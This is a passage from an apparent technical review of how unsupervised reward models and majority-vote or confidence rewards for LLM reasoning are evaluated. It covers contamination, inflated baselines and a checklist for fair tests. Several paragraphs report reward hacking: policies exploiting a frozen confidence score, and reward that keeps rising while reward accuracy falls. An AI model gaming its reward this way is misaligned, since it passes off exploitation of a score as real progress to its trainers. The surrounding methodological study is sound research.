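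In the web-text experiments, the policies are Llama models, which are less prone to improve under random rewards, but the untrained control still produced up to 86% of the gain. The contamination risk here is mostly in the reward model. If its backbone has memorized that a problem's answer is 7, it can score solutions ending in 7 higher without evaluating their reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns more generally that contamination can inflate reward model scores.

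Contamination can also narrow the gap between two reward models, in the extreme case to a tie. Suppose one model picks the right answer on 80% of new problems and the other on 70%, but both score 95% on problems their shared backbone has memorized. If half of the test problems are memorized, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. Using the same backbone treats both models equally, but it doesn't restore the lost 5 points.

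### Rewards from confidence and agreement

Some methods use no separate reward model and instead reward the policy for confidence or for agreement among its own answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that such rewards mostly strengthen the preferences a policy already has.

Take a reward of 1 for giving the majority answer. If p is the current probability of that answer and β the strength of the penalty for changing the policy, then training to the optimum gives

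new p = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β set to 1, the majority answer's probability rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

He et al. tested unsupervised rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked as well as rewards based on known answers. Later, the model's answers to the same problem agreed more and more while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer instead led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability, and rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition.

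With majority-vote rewards, Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed around step 200, but the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed around step 40. A researcher who trained only the Qwen model and stopped at step 100 could report success, even though the same method would already have failed on Llama.

Training stayed stable for all 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. In one run, accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC rose even though nearly all of the 32 majority answers were wrong. This looks much like the incorrect-reward result on Qwen2.5-Math. Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation in Qwen3, so improvements on those two tests may be weak evidence about the reward.

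He and colleagues see more promise in external signals, which come from outside the policy's own preferences. Such signals can come from running a program, checking a formal proof, or unlabelled text, which the web-text reward model was trained on. They tested a related idea on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Its solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The policy judged its own solutions, and its judgments became less accurate until about step 200, then recovered. An instruction-tuned Qwen3 model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base model learned with only one of the two judging prompts they tried, so this kind of signal still depends on how well the model checks solutions.

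ICM and uPRM fall between the two groups. Their labels come from a language model's own predictions, but the finished reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. Changes in the policy therefore can't shift the reward, though the policy can still learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy exploited a frozen confidence score at around step 100, while a score that changed with the policy went 150 steps without being exploited.

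### Majority vote as a free baseline

In best-of-N selection, the policy has already written the answers, so a majority vote takes almost no extra compute, while a reward model has to process every answer. The reward model can beat the vote only on problems where the most frequent answer is wrong and a correct one is among the samples, and its losses on other problems must not exceed those gains.

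Suppose the vote is right on 74 of 100 problems, and 15 of the others have a right answer among the samples. A reward model that picks the right answer on 9 of those 15 but overturns 10 correct votes gets 73 problems right, one fewer than the vote. It may still do much better than picking an answer at random, so reporting only that comparison would make it look useful. Most of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored lower than the vote.

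The vote is also a strong baseline for training. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This can happen because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If the right answer is 7 and eight samples give 5, 5, 9, 12, 3, 8, 20 and 1, the vote wrongly picks 5. The two 5s wrongly get a reward of 1 and the other six answers correctly get 0, so 75% of the rewards are correct. But training reinforces only the two 5s, which are both wrong, so reward accuracy overstates how good the vote is.

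Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare. It cannot rank two proofs or two essays, so a reward model that only ties with voting on mathematics might still be useful for tasks like these. The model would have to be tested on those tasks, because it can match voting on mathematics just by recognising common answers.

An unsupervised reward model should also beat its own backbone when the backbone is prompted to act as a judge and write out its reasons. Neither uPRM nor the 32B image head beat its backbone in this comparison.

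### Gains that start from too low a score

A reported gain can also be overstated because the starting score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared the reported starting accuracies with official figures and standardised evaluations. In most of the papers the starting score was substantially too low, and some of the trained models did worse than the properly measured starting model. Chandak and colleagues suggest causes including unsuitable sampling temperatures, tight length limits and programs that failed to find the answer in the model's output.

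Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the random-reward work, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as the 21.4 points gained by training with rewards decided by coin toss. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template lowered the accuracy of the base Qwen models, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy they had without the template.

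Starting scores for the same model also differ between papers. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scores 41.6% on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' experiments and 49.2% in Ye and colleagues' experiments. If both papers reported a final accuracy of 75%, the gain would be 7.6 points larger in Shao and colleagues' paper.

Length limits have a similar effect. Suppose a policy solves 60% of problems when it finishes, but the limit cuts off 30% of its answers. Its measured accuracy is 42%. If training shortens its answers so that only 5% are cut off, measured accuracy rises to 57% without any improvement in reasoning. This may have happened in the web-text experiments, which used a 512-token limit.

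The program that checks answers can also be wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers on MATH-500. A policy that learns the format the checker accepts gains points for answers that were already right. Running a second, more tolerant checker on every answer from before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

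### Conditions for a fair test

Each of the following conditions guards against a failure that has already occurred.

| Condition | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Both reward models start from the same backbone and learn from the same prompts and answers | With the same labels, Qwen and Llama backbones differed by ten points on mathematics |
| The test includes a coin-toss reward and an untrained head, each with several seeds | Both raised policies' accuracy substantially, and random rewards varied widely between runs |
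| The test includes majority vote and a prompted judge | Many reward models lost to one or the other |
| The problems are newer than every backbone involved | Qwen2.5-Math completed over half of MATH-500 from memory |
| The policies come from more than one family | Random rewards helped Qwen2.5 but mostly not Llama or OLMo2 |
| Researchers choose settings and stopping points without test labels | Web-text results were the highest of several test scores |
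| The supervised model gets several label budgets | Gold labels gained about ten points more with 30,000 examples, while most unsupervised methods gained nothing |
| The starting policy gets a good prompt and enough room to finish | A change of prompt was worth almost as much as training |

A coin-toss reward doesn't depend on the answer, so any gain from training with it comes from the policy and the training algorithm. An untrained head, however, always gives the same text the same score, and may happen to give short or tidy answers higher scores. If a trained reward model beats the coin toss but not the untrained head, its training has added nothing useful.

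The hardest condition to meet is that the problems be new to the model. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so at an accuracy of 20% the standard error is about seven points, even if the policy answers each problem many times. Arithmetic problems can be generated without limit, but they cover a narrow range of reasoning. Changing the numbers in old problems removes memorised answers but keeps the familiar methods. A sensible test would combine recent contest problems from several sources with generated ones, with separate results for each. It would also need to be repeated with new problems for later backbones, because problems that are new to Qwen2.5 may be in their training data.

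Few studies in this field use a second model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. OLMo would be a good addition because its training data is public, so researchers can search it for the test problems.

Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating the feedback separately from the policy. For reward models, this means checking scores against known answers on the policy's own solutions throughout training. These checks must not influence when training stops, because the labels would then become part of the method. Gupta and Joshi describe a majority-vote run in which reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

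A fair test of uPRM could train one Qwen and one OLMo policy with each of six rewards: uPRM, sPRM, the prompted judge, agreement with the majority answer, agreement with the known answer, and a coin toss. It would use several seeds for each reward and the same maximum length throughout. It would also set the stopping rule in advance, along with how close two results must be to count as a match. Comparing uPRM with versions of sPRM trained on 1,000, 10,000 and all available labelled solutions would show how many labels uPRM replaces.

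### When the question is only cost

A developer who only wants to know which method gives the best results for a certain budget can compare reward models with different backbones and training data. A better backbone is a legitimate reason to choose a supervised model if it is available at the same price. Comparing against an untrained head also matters less, because the developer doesn't need to know where a gain came from. Testing one policy family is enough if the developer will use only that family, and testing one label budget is enough if that budget is fixed.

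Comparing against simple alternatives matters even more. If majority voting, a better prompt or choosing at random gives the same accuracy, there is no reason to use a reward model. The test also still needs new problems, because users will mostly ask questions that the model has not seen. The comparison should include any labels used to choose settings, along with the computing time for generating answers and running the reward model.
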